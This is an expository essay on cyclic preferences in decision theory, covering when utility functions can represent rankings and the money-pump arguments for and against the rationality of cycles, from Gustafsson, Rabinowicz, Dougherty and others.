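# Cyclic preferences: whether they are irrational, and when a utility function can represent them

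## Preferences, cycles and what a utility function requires

An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers B to A and C to B, but prefers A to C. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, usually treat this pattern as a defect. Economists assume in most of their models that it never occurs, and many philosophers think that no fully rational agent could have it. Others disagree, partly because cycles occur in ordinary cases where it is hard to identify a mistake.

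In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives one such case, a coffee drinker who has a sweet tooth but also wants to cut down on sugar. Cups A, B and C contain three lumps, two lumps and one lump of sugar. She cannot taste a difference of one lump, so when two cups differ by one lump she prefers the healthier cup, which means B over A and C over B. She can taste a difference of two lumps, so she prefers the sweeter A over C. Each preference has a sensible reason behind it, so any problem lies in having all three together.

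### The basic relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, such as rating X above Y. In *Preference and Choice*, Oyama (2025) starts as economists usually do from a single relation, "at least as good as", and defines the others from it. An agent strictly prefers B to A when the agent rates B at least as good as A but does not rate A at least as good as B. The agent is indifferent between them when it rates each at least as good as the other. Below, "prefers" always means strict preference.

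The definition of strict preference rules out both preferring A to itself and preferring A to B while also preferring B to A. A preference cycle therefore needs at least three options, and these definitions allow a cycle of three.

A ranking is complete when, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates a failure of completeness with someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. She prefers neither, but she is not indifferent either. The difference shows up when one option gets slightly worse. If the apple costs a dollar more, someone who was indifferent between the two fruits would normally prefer the orange, while someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference.

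Transitivity requires that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. The standard counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the cup before it. A drinker who dislikes sugar and cares only about taste is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but prefers the first cup to the last. If her preferences were transitive, her indifference between neighbouring cups would make her indifferent between the first and last cups too, so her preferences are not transitive.

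But she has no preference cycle, since she has no strict preference between neighbours in the row. Her preferences are still acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences, however long, leads back to its starting point. Transitivity implies acyclicity. If an agent prefers C to B and B to A, transitivity makes it prefer C to A, and then it cannot also prefer A to C. The sugar row shows that acyclic preferences need not be transitive.

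Failures of the mild kind can combine to produce real cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case, due to George Schumm, of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer finds box 1's red ball nicer than box 2's, box 2's green ball nicer than box 3's, and box 3's blue ball nicer than box 1's. Every other comparison within a colour is a tie. So she prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. This cycle appears when she combines the colours. Within red alone, she prefers the first ball to the second and is indifferent between the third and each of the others.

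### Which rankings have a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. A preference cycle cannot have one, and the proof takes a line. The numbers would have to satisfy

u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C),

which together make u(A) greater than itself.

If a list of options is finite, a utility function exists whenever the ranking of those options is complete and transitive. This kind of result is called a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described by a utility function of a stated kind. Oyama defines u(x) as the number of options on the list that x is at least as good as, counting x itself, and leaves his students to check that this function represents the ranking.

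Suppose first that x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. So x's count is no smaller than y's, and u(x) ≥ u(y).

Now suppose that x is not at least as good as y. By completeness, y is at least as good as x, so by transitivity every option counted for x is also counted for y. The count for y also includes y itself, which the count for x does not. So u(y) > u(x). Together, the two cases show that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y, as the theorem claims.

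If an agent ranks C first and is indifferent between A and B, counting the options that each option is at least as good as, including itself, gives 3 for C and 2 each for A and B. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well, because the function represents only the order of the options, not the strength of the agent's preferences. In a cycle, each option is at least as good as itself and one other, so A, B and C all score 2. Equal scores represent indifference among the three, but the cyclic agent is not indifferent between any two of them.

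The theorem also has a converse. Numbers themselves stand in a complete and transitive order, so any ranking that a utility function represents must be complete and transitive. With infinitely many options the two conditions are no longer enough. The usual example ranks pairs of real numbers by the first member and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before it looks at the next. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this warning to finite lists, but the counting proof shows that to be a slip.)

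If preferences over a finite list of options are acyclic but not transitive, they have only a one-way utility. Whenever the agent prefers x to y, x has the higher number, but x can have the higher number without being preferred. To construct this utility, we find an option to which the agent prefers nothing, give it the highest number, remove it from the list, and repeat with the remaining options, giving each a lower number than the last. Such an option always exists, because otherwise we could keep moving to a preferred option until we returned to one already visited, which would be a cycle.

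However, the numbers do not determine the preferences. Suppose a drinker cares only about taste, likes sweetness, and can tell three lumps of sugar from one, but cannot tell two lumps from either one or three. She prefers three lumps to one and is indifferent between the other pairs. If one, two and three lumps are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the option she prefers has the higher number, but two lumps also have a higher number than one, even though she does not prefer them. No other numbering helps, because her two indifferences would require all three numbers to be equal, while her preference requires the numbers for one and three lumps to differ. Adding a threshold solves the problem, so that she prefers x to y only when x's number exceeds y's by more than a set amount, such as 1.5 in her case. For acyclic rankings in general, the threshold may have to differ from pair to pair, and then the thresholds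 contain much of the information about the preferences.

A cycle rules out even a one-way utility, because the one-line proof used only the requirement that preferred options get higher numbers. In this respect, a cycle is a more serious obstacle than an inability to compare two options. A formula that fits a cycle cannot simply assign a number to each option. Regret theory, for example, assigns a number to each pair of options instead.

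### What the theorem takes for granted

Yildiz (2015), in *Choice Theory*, begins with a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive alternatives. The theorem applies to whatever alternatives someone puts in the set, and it includes no test for whether they are the right ones. Even in an ordinary case, the choice of alternatives matters. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to burn the wood or build with it, so "wood" may be too coarse an alternative to have a fixed place in her ranking.

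Changing what is being ranked can remove a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If we split A into two outcomes, A with B as the alternative and A with C as the alternative, we can assign a utility of 1 to A with B as the alternative, 2 to B, 3 to C, and 4 to A with C as the alternative. These numbers fit all three preferences, provided that the agent's remaining preferences are consistent with this ranking. One could also rank memory states, which combine the agent's present situation with its record of what came before. This may remove a cycle that appears when situations are ranked without that record.

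*Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if outcomes can be divided as finely as one likes, any apparent violation of a rational requirement disappears under some division. So the claim that no utility function fits an agent is incomplete until someone specifies what the function is supposed to rank. Any limit on dividing outcomes has to rest on a view about which differences an agent may reasonably care about, which is a view about rationality, not mathematics.

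### Cycles in choices

Preferences are attitudes, and nobody observes them directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Economists still infer preferences from choices, counting an option as at least as good as another if the person picks it from some set containing both. By that rule, someone who takes B over A on Monday, C over B on Tuesday and A over C on Wednesday reveals cyclic preferences.

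The inference assumes that one fixed ranking lay behind all three choices. But tastes change with habit, hunger and the company people keep, and a person whose ranking shifted between Monday and Wednesday may have had no cycle on any single day. She may also have made a mistake, by reaching for the wrong box or misjudging what was in it. Or she may like variety. If A, B and C are dinners, she may be ranking whole weeks of dinners, and may prefer a week of different meals to a week of the same one.

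Indifference can also produce cyclic choices. Someone who has no preference among the three options and tosses a fair coin for each pair will choose in a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. A single round of three choices is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Repeated choices, made close together and with the options described the same way each time, would be stronger evidence.

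People also have preferences that they never get to act on, such as a preference about which prize comes up in a lottery. Preferences of this sort could be cyclic without the person's behaviour ever showing it.

### Three meanings of "irrational"

Cyclic preferences may be called irrational because they expose the agent to loss by its own standards. The usual argument for this is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. On Gustafsson's account, a money pump is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows in advance what decisions it faces, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The agent must also care about money, since otherwise giving it away is no loss by the agent's own standards.

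Another objection is that the agent has no best option. When A, B and C are all available, whichever one the agent takes, it prefers another. A rule that permits an option only if the agent prefers no available alternative to it therefore permits none of the three. The economist Gordon Tullock used this point in 1964 to argue that a cyclic agent will regret any choice it makes from the three, and that this regret may itself be a sign of irrationality, even if nobody exploits the agent.

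How much this proves is debatable. The difficulty arises only when all three options are available at once; facing any two, the agent knows which it prefers. There are also weaker rules of choice, including one that excludes an option only if the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything the option beats. In a three-way cycle no option has such a rival, so the rule permits all three. The agent can then act. The rule gives it no more guidance than indifference would, but people are often indifferent and nobody thinks them irrational for it.

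The remaining objection is that the agent's preferences conflict with one another, even if it never loses anything or faces all three options at once. An agent that refused every trade would avoid exploitation but could still face this objection. The objection is hard to make precise because a three-way cycle doesn't contain a plain contradiction, such as preferring B to A and A to B. The preferences conflict only if they must be transitive, which is the point in dispute.

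The philosopher Donald Davidson tried to supply the missing step by appealing to the meaning of "preferred to". He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what assigning numbers to lengths meant, and that the same goes for "preferred to". Taken strictly, this argument shows that an observer would have misdescribed the coffee drinker in saying that she had those three preferences among the cups, not that her preferences would be irrational. Yet the description of her preferences and her reasons for them seems intelligible. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that transitivity constrains rational preferences only in some cases. If he is right, a cycle alone would not establish a conflict, and someone who alleges one has to find it in the particular preferences and the reasons for them.

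## Three job contracts: the money pump, and a version that works against foresight

Gustafsson opens his book with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an assistant professorship at $6,000 and an associate professorship at $5,500. He has heard that she would prefer the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more, and he hints that an exchange is possible. She slips him $20. He then mentions the associate post, which has more prestige than the assistant post for only a little less money, and she slips him another $20. Finally he offers her the full professorship, which she prefers to the associate post for the same reason, and she pays a third time. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is suggesting the assistant contract again.

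Contract A is the full professorship, B the assistant post and C the associate post, in the order she holds them. She prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Her reasons resemble the coffee drinker's. A $500 gap in salary is too small to outweigh one step in rank, but a $1,000 gap outweighs two.

The example comes from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. They may have wanted to show only that she would regret whichever of the three contracts she chose, not that she could be exploited. Gustafsson has defended this reading, and Tullock made the same complaint about regret in 1964. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. The idea that badly structured attitudes lead to a sure loss is older. In work published in 1931, Frank Ramsey argued that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that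 together lose money whatever happens.

The dean's scheme works only on a cycle of strict preferences. The drinker with 1,000 cups of coffee is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so nobody can charge her for moving from one to the next. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument therefore does not fully defend transitivity, even if it succeeds against cycles.

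### What the dean relies on

Two of the three payments are unnecessary. The dean could let her swap A for B and B for C for free, and charge her only when she wants A back. She would still pay for a contract she could have kept for nothing. Most discussions use this simpler scheme.

The dean relies on her being willing to pay that fee. The full professorship less the fee, written A−, is a souring of A, meaning a version that is worse in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. Gustafsson assumes that if a rational agent prefers A to C, there is some souring of A that she still prefers to C. This assumption seems mild, and without it she could escape by never paying for anything. It could fail for someone who cares only about whole coins and finds even the smallest coin too high a price. The dean can then charge her a small chance of losing a coin. He makes a profit only some of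 the time, but he never risks anything himself.

He also relies on her treating each trade as if it were the last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. Making a plan is not enough to protect her. Suppose she considers every option she could end up with and uses the permissive rule from the previous section, which lets a cyclic agent choose any of A, B and C. The rule excludes A−, because she prefers A both to A− and to C, the only option she likes less than A−. So she may plan to make two free swaps and stop at C. But once she has C, she can no longer get A, and she pays to swap C for A−. Her mistake was to adopt a plan without considering whether she would carry it out.

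### An agent who sees the offers coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who can see where the trades lead may refuse them. The objection is hard to dismiss because the money-pump argument relies on the agent knowing all the offers in advance. We can work out what such an agent would do by backward induction, which starts by predicting her last choice and uses each prediction to settle the choice before it.

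At the last offer, she holds C and would pay to swap it for A−, which she prefers. At the offer before that, she holds B and can have C, but taking C would lead to A−. She prefers B to A, so presumably she also prefers B to A with a fee attached, and she declines. At the first offer, she holds A and accepting would therefore leave her with B, which she prefers, so she accepts.

She leaves the dean's office with the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the contract she came in with, and she has paid nothing. Even at the original price of $20 a swap, she would pay once and get a contract she prefers in return.

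For some years, foresight seemed to be enough to stop the money pump. Even Edward McClennen, a leading critic of backward induction, granted that such reasoning defeats the pump. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz recalls that he argued the same until the autumn of 1997, when he found a pump that foresight does not stop.

In Rabinowicz's version the dean is persistent. In each of exactly three rounds, he offers her the contract she prefers to the one she holds: B if she holds A, C if she holds B, and A− if she holds C. If she declines, he makes the same offer in the next round, so declining no longer guarantees that she keeps what she has.

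In the final round she accepts whatever he offers, because she prefers it to what she holds. In the second round, if she holds B, accepting gives her C and then A−, while declining leaves her with B, which she will swap for C. She prefers A− to C, so she accepts. If she still holds A, accepting gives her B and then C, while declining leads to B. She prefers C to B, so she accepts. In the first round, accepting therefore leads to A− and declining leads to C, so she accepts. She makes all three trades and ends up with her original contract, minus the fee.

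The argument is weak where it relies on predictions about what she would do after a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she made the opening swap, she would stubbornly refuse the next two offers and finish with B. Accepting would then lead to B and declining to C, so she ought to decline. The stubborn refusals would happen only if she made the mistake of accepting. So an agent who never actually chooses irrationally can hold this prediction and keep her money. To rule out the prediction, Rabinowicz has to assume that she would choose rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after choosing irrationally.

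Rabinowicz replied that three rounds are too few to destroy an agent's confidence in her own rationality. If she starts out firmly convinced of it, she can explain a lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty answers in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this covers only agents who start with that conviction. Someone less sure of herself might see two lapses in a row as a sign that she is disposed to choose badly, and then she has no good reason to expect that she will choose sensibly in the third round.

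### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids most of this difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. He first offers to let her pay the fee and keep A. If she declines, he offers to swap her A for C for free. If she declines that too, he offers to swap her A for B, also for free. If she declines all three, she keeps A and pays nothing.

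At the last offer, she would take B because she prefers it to A. So when she is offered C, she would be choosing between C now and B a moment later, and she prefers C. The opening offer is then a choice between A− and C, and she prefers A−. So she pays the dean for a contract she already has.

Here the agent pays because she looks ahead. A myopic agent would refuse to pay for A when she already has it, refuse to exchange A for C, which she likes less, and then exchange A for B, which would leave her better off than when she started. The Upfront Money Pump therefore exploits the agent with foresight but not the myopic one, the reverse of the standard pump.

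It also requires less trust in her future rationality, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need only assume that, as long as she has not yet chosen irrationally, she chooses rationally and trusts herself to do so. They argue by contradiction.

Suppose it is rational to decline the opening offer. Then she reaches the offer of C without having made a mistake. If it were also rational to decline C, she would reach the last offer without a mistake and take B there, and she would know this beforehand. But she prefers C to B, so declining C cannot be rational. She therefore takes C, and at the opening offer she can predict that she will. But she prefers A− to C, so declining the opening offer was not rational, which contradicts the supposition.

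The same proof does not work for the pump with repeated offers. To prove that declining the first swap is irrational in that pump, one must show that accepting it leads to A−. But more offers follow if she accepts, and if accepting is a mistake, the assumption does not determine what she will do next.

The proof establishes that declining is irrational, but not that paying is rational. If both were irrational, she would have no rational option. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz respond that paying can be rational. It is rational if she expects that she would take C after declining, and she may well expect that.

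The fee can be as large as the dean likes, provided that her preferences between neighbouring contracts in the cycle hold whenever the preferred one costs only a cent more than the other, however much they both cost. The dean then plans a much longer series of offers, which opens with A for $1,000,000.02 and drops by a cent each time, ending with A for three cents, C for two cents and B for one cent. At each point she prefers the current offer to what she would get by waiting. So she pays more than a million dollars for a contract that she could have kept by declining all 100,000,002 offers. Few people's preferences about academic rank would stay the same at costs this large. But the argument only requires that she pay something for a contract she could have kept.

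The scheme also works for cycles of any length. The dean again first charges her to keep what she has, then offers the other options in turn, from the one just below hers in the cycle round to the one she prefers to her own. Longer cycles matter because each preference in them can have very strong support. Rabinowicz describes an agent who compares 100 options on 100 criteria and prefers whichever of two options does better on most of them. The rankings can be arranged so that each preference in a cycle of all 100 options has 99 criteria in its favour and one against.

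### Exploitation without predictions

Dougherty's own proposal does not rely on backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of each. A seller offers to let her trade a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry, then a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, then a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla. He offers each trade whether or not she accepted the earlier ones.

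Jones can judge the first deal without predicting how she will respond to the two later ones. The table shows what she would end up with for each combination of responses.

| Later deals | If she accepts the opening deal | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only chocolate for strawberry | 0 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 2 chocolate |
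| Accepts only vanilla for chocolate | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 0 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 0 chocolate |
| Refuses both | 0 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting gives her one more pint of strawberry, one less pint of vanilla and slightly less money. She prefers strawberry to vanilla by more than that amount of money, so whatever she does later, she prefers to accept. This is dominance reasoning, which means choosing an option because it is better whatever else happens. The same reasoning applies to the other two deals, so she accepts all three and ends up with the pints she started with and less money.

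Dougherty admits that the argument has a narrow range. It requires that Jones's preference between two flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. It does not apply to someone whose preferences cycle over single pints but become transitive once she has two or more, and he sees no way to extend it to her. It also does not apply to the academic in the dean's office, who cannot hold all three posts at once.

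Jones's decisions must also not affect one another. If accepting the opening deal would cause her to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and so she refuses. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her choices do not change her preferences and that she decides each deal on her preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because one choice might still damage her rationality and lead her to turn down a later trade precisely because she preferred it. So the argument that an agent with indivisible options can be exploited still depends on backward induction.

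### Regulating oneself

*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends cyclic agents with a rule of self-regulation. As Gustafsson describes it, the agent should, where possible, avoid any option that may lead, through rationally permitted choices, to a result she would have rejected in a direct choice among everything available. In a direct choice among A, A−, B and C, the permissive rule excludes only A−. So in the Upfront Money Pump she declines to pay at the start and avoids exploitation.

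Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction applies to her as well and shows that declining is irrational. Ahmed has replied that even if declining is irrational, she avoids exploitation. Gustafsson dismisses this reply as irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it is relevant to whether they are exploitable. If an agent can keep her money by regulating herself, cyclic preferences do not guarantee a loss. The charge of irrationality then depends on whether she is right to ignore backward induction.

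Gustafsson constructs a pump that self-regulation does not stop. Applied to the three contracts, it starts with the academic holding a lottery ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal chances. The dean offers to leave her alone with her ticket if she pays one fee. If she declines, he waits for the draw and then offers to exchange the contract she has won for the one she prefers to it, for two fees. The fees are small enough that she would accept the exchange whichever contract she had won.

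Declining therefore gives her the same equal chances of A, B and C, less two fees. Paying now gives her the same chances less one fee, so she pays now. Self-regulation cannot help, because she must either pay or decline, and both lead to something worse than the free ticket. The argument also assumes that when two lotteries give the same chances of the same contracts, she prefers the one with the lower fees.

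The lottery also creates a conflict in her preferences, even if nobody exploits her. When she compares the results draw by draw, she prefers having made the exchange every time, even if it costs two fees. But the exchange leaves her overall chances unchanged, so by that measure she pays more for the same lottery. If she accepts both ways of comparing lotteries, her preferences are inconsistent.

### What the agent cannot secure

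Several philosophers have objected that it is not irrational for the agent to pay at the start of the Upfront Money Pump. To keep A for free, she would need to decline three offers, and at the start she cannot make her later self decline the last two. If she cannot keep A for free, paying for it may be the best she can do.

Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. The only thing that stops her from securing A is that she would later exchange it, and she would exchange it because her preferences form a cycle.

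This reply seems right about the source of the trouble. It isn't clear what she would bind herself to if she could. She might commit to keeping A, but from the start she prefers B to A, C to B, and A− to C, and these preferences don't change later. Being able to bind herself would let her keep her money, but it would not give her a best plan.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended such agents by comparing an agent at different times to different people. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated, though neither has made a mistake. Perhaps the same is true of the cyclic agent's successive selves. Gustafsson replies that a Prisoner's Dilemma exists only because the players want different things. The agent's successive selves all have the same preferences, and each knows what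 the earlier ones did, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

### The premises of the finished argument

A person may accept that cyclic agents can be exploited and still deny that they are irrational. Rabinowicz took this position after discovering his pump. He held that if cyclic preferences are irrational, something other than exploitability has to show it. He compared the cyclic agent with someone whose present beliefs do not match the beliefs she expects to have later. A persistent bookmaker can exploit her too, but it is doubtful that this proves her irrational. For example, it is not a mistake for her to expect that she will be overconfident about her driving after a few drinks. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left the question open in 2020.

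Gustafsson's book does give an answer, and it sets out what the answer requires:

- A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at the points she can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept by walking away from every offer.
- A rational agent who prefers one option to another also prefers some souring of it to the other.
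- Only the options still reachable bear on what it is rational to choose now. This is Decision-Tree Separability.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to break a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The last premise extends the conclusion from one dean to everyone with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson holds that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether a person is rational should not depend on which offers she happens to meet. So cyclic preferences can't be defended by saying that such deans are rare. Saying that the preferences sometimes do people good doesn't help either, since he does not claim that they are harmful on the whole. But someone who thinks of rationality as coping well with the situations one is likely to face has little reason to accept this premise,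 and without it the pump shows only that cyclic preferences are a risk.

Decision-Tree Separability has critics too. Someone who remembers that she could have kept A for free might refuse to pay for it later, and the online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions whether Gustafsson is entitled to assume otherwise. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* also rejects the principle, and adds that a scheme exploits someone only if its options match what she values. For example, a person who repeatedly pays to be moved from city to city has lost nothing by her own standards if she wanted the travel.

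The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a different worry, that the argument depends on two standards with separate justifications. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get what she then prefers among the options still open. Condemning a whole course of action because a better plan was available at the start makes sense if she aims to satisfy her preferences over the original options. Thoma argues that neither aim supports both standards. Gustafsson replies that an agent can adopt both aims, since they never conflict for agents who maximise expected utility, and that an agent who must violate one of them is irrational, as he claims. But this reply gives a cyclic agent who accepts only one of the standards no reason to accept the other.

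The premise that the offers are possible can fail when the options cannot all belong to one series of choices. A cycle from population ethics may be an example. Many people prefer a large, very happy population to a far bigger one whose lives are barely worth living. They prefer that bigger population to one made up of the original happy people and a great many others whose lives are slightly worse than those in the bigger population. And they prefer this mixed population to the happy one alone, since the extra lives are worth living and harm nobody. But if each person could have come into existence only through the exact chain of events that produced her, no single series of offers could include the same people in each population as the cycle requires, and the pump could not be set up. Gustafsson finds this view of identity dubious. He argues that nobody thinks a person could have died in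 only one way, and he sees no reason to treat the beginning of a life differently from its end.

### Endless offers

If an agent has a utility function, a finite series of offers without chance events cannot make her pay for something she could have kept. At her last choice, she takes the option with the higher number. At the choice before that, she compares what she can have now with the best she would get by going on, and so on back to the start. This backward induction leads her to the option with the highest number she could reach anywhere in the series. Since A has a higher number than A−, she never ends up with A− when she could have had A.

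An endless series has no last choice from which to reason backward, and critics have used such series to argue that money pumps prove too much. Suppose someone offers an agent a little money, then a little more, and so on forever. She can stop after any offer and keep what she has received, but if she accepts every offer, she must return it all and pay a penalty. Accepting each offer is better than stopping just before it, so it seems that she should always accept. If she does, she loses money, although she only preferred more money to less.

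Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer. If it did, she would predict at the start that she would go on accepting forever. She would then expect to pay the penalty if she accepted the first offer and nothing if she declined it, so she should decline, contrary to the requirement. He also shows that rationality does not even permit her to accept every offer, using a slightly more cautious form of backward induction that rules out an option if it might rationally lead to something worse than any result of the alternative.

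She now knows what to avoid but not when to stop. If her rule were to stop at the first opportunity, the exploiter could open the series by asking for a small payment to go away, and she would pay it. She could plan to stop after some enormous number of offers, but when she reached that number she would have no more reason to stop than before. She could also draw lots at each offer, with a small chance of stopping. That would end the series eventually, if she could resist drawing again when the result was to stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should act only on reasons she would still find compelling later, and that this leads her to keep what she has and accept nothing. This recommendation is odd, because she would be turning down free money that she could take and walk away with.

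He acknowledges, though, that she gives up a sure benefit whatever she does, because wherever she stops, she could have gained more by stopping one offer later. If that were a sign of irrationality, it would be irrational to want more money. So Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, where someone else takes her money without risking anything.

This restriction excludes some schemes that would otherwise count against cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz had earlier found one in which a cyclic agent keeps A at the start, although she would have received A and a bonus by accepting every trade. The philosopher John Cantwell designed another in which she always pays for some option she could have had for free, but not necessarily the one she started with. She may finish with something she prefers to her original option, and the other party may have to give up something valuable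 to get her money. Gustafsson therefore counts neither scheme as exploitation.

But for the agent, missing a $20 bonus can be the same loss as paying a $20 fee, and it is hard to see why her rationality should depend on whether anyone profits from her loss. One could instead count forgone benefits as a sign of irrationality only in finite series, where an agent who has a utility function and reasons backwards never forgoes one. Both schemes would then count against cyclic preferences again, and wanting more money would not count as irrational, but one would need a reason to treat endless series differently.

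## The trader who remembers earlier offers and refuses to be exploited

The academic in the dean's office might defend herself by keeping her cyclic preferences but remembering every offer and refusing to complete any series of trades that would leave her paying for what she already had. This protects her from the dean's original scheme. She swaps the full professorship (A) for the assistant post (B) and then B for the associate post (C), both for free. When the dean offers to return A for a fee, she remembers that she started with A and refuses. She prefers A minus the fee (A−) to C, so refusing goes against her preference, but she leaves with C and all her money.

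The Upfront Money Pump is harder for her. The dean first charges her to keep A, then offers two free swaps, and stops as soon as she accepts. The table compares how three agents with her preferences would respond if they knew all the offers in advance.

| Offer | Reasons backward from the last offer | Only refuses to be exploited | Has resolved to keep A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A for a fee | Accepts and ends up with A− | Declines, although she expects to end up with C and prefers A− to C | Declines, since she prefers A to A− |
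| Swap A for C | No offer | Accepts, since she would otherwise take B next and prefers C to B | Declines, since she prefers A to C |
| Swap A for B | No offer | No offer | Declines, although she prefers B to A |

The agent in the third column applies her rule only once, at the first offer, which she declines because paying the fee would break the rule. No later offer involves a fee, so she then follows her preferences and ends up with C. She could foresee this at the start, and she prefers A− to C. The rule saves her the fee, but by her own ranking she does worse than the agent who paid. Her memory doesn't help either, because at the first offer there are no earlier offers to remember.

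To keep A, she needs a stricter plan of declining all three offers, and she has to stick to it at the last one, when she would rather have B. She could also plan to decline the first two offers and take B, but then she turns down C knowing that she will end up with B, which she likes less. So she can get any of the three contracts for free, but each requires her to act against exactly one of her preferences, and only the agent who pays the fee never acts against any.

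### Separability and memory

The case against such plans relies on Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's premise that only the options still reachable affect what it is rational to choose now. Suppose the academic has declined two offers and can now swap A for B. If this were the dean's only offer, refusing would be irrational, since she prefers B. According to the principle, refusing is just as irrational after two earlier offers.

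The past can still matter, because earlier choices determine which options are left, and what she has seen of the dean may change what she expects him to do next. The principle rules out only treating an option differently because another option used to be available.

Some readers of Gustafsson's book have complained that money pumps assume agents without memory. An agent with a memory, they argue, could look over the whole series at the start, choose a result that doesn't involve paying for what she started with, and stick to it. Replying to a similar proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson denies that his argument depends on anyone having a poor memory. The agent may remember that she could have had A for free, but he claims that this gives her no reason now to reject A−.

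Another answer to the complaint, found online, is that expected utility theory, which money pumps are supposed to support, deals with single choices and doesn't account for earlier offers. Applying it to a whole life of choices would require ranking entire futures. Even if this is right, much of the complaint stands, because an agent who ranks entire futures may care how she came to hold A.

Another answer is that the trader's memory is irrelevant, because an acyclic ranking is the more useful way to describe anything that tries to achieve results. But someone trying to achieve results may care about the course of events as well as its end, and she may not regard getting the same contract back as returning to the same outcome. A reply in the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* defends money pumps but grants that they make a substantive assumption that past trades do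 not influence what the agent now prefers.

### Six ways of sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen proposed an alternative called resolute choice. A resolute agent follows the plan she has adopted, even where she would choose otherwise without it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions, which differ in what adopting a plan is supposed to change.

In the Counter-Preferential Approach, remembering earlier offers changes only what the trader chooses. At the last offer, she keeps A while still preferring B. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because her preference for B already takes account of everything she cares about. A defender can reply that without her plan to keep A, she would have paid the fee. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to adopt the plan, but not a reason to carry it out at the last offer, when the alternative to A is B, which she prefers, rather than A−.

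The Conservative Approach also changes only her choices, but it is less demanding, since she follows her plan unless she prefers not to. This doesn't help in the Upfront Money Pump, because at the last offer she prefers B. It could help someone who cannot compare two options and might otherwise end up with a loss. Gustafsson accepts that such a person may follow her plan, but he doesn't see why it would be irrational to abandon it if she has no preference for following it.

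In the Constraint Approach, adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can usually break their plans. She could bind herself, for instance by promising a friend a large sum if she accepts any offer, but the original problem did not include that option. If we add it, we can also make it so expensive that she would rather not use it, and then she faces the original offers again.

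On the Revision Approach, her preferences change when she decides to keep A. She comes to prefer A to everything else on offer, so the later offers no longer tempt her. Gustafsson makes the same point about extra options, but his main objection is that this defence concedes that something was wrong with her cyclic preferences, since she must replace them to avoid exploitation.

This concession is smaller if the change is temporary. Thoma (2017) points out in *Advice for the Steady* that an agent might adjust her preferences for one series of choices and otherwise keep her cycle. The money pump would then show only that she should sometimes suspend her cyclic preferences. To conclude that she should never have them, Gustafsson needs his further premise that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent into irrationality in at least one.

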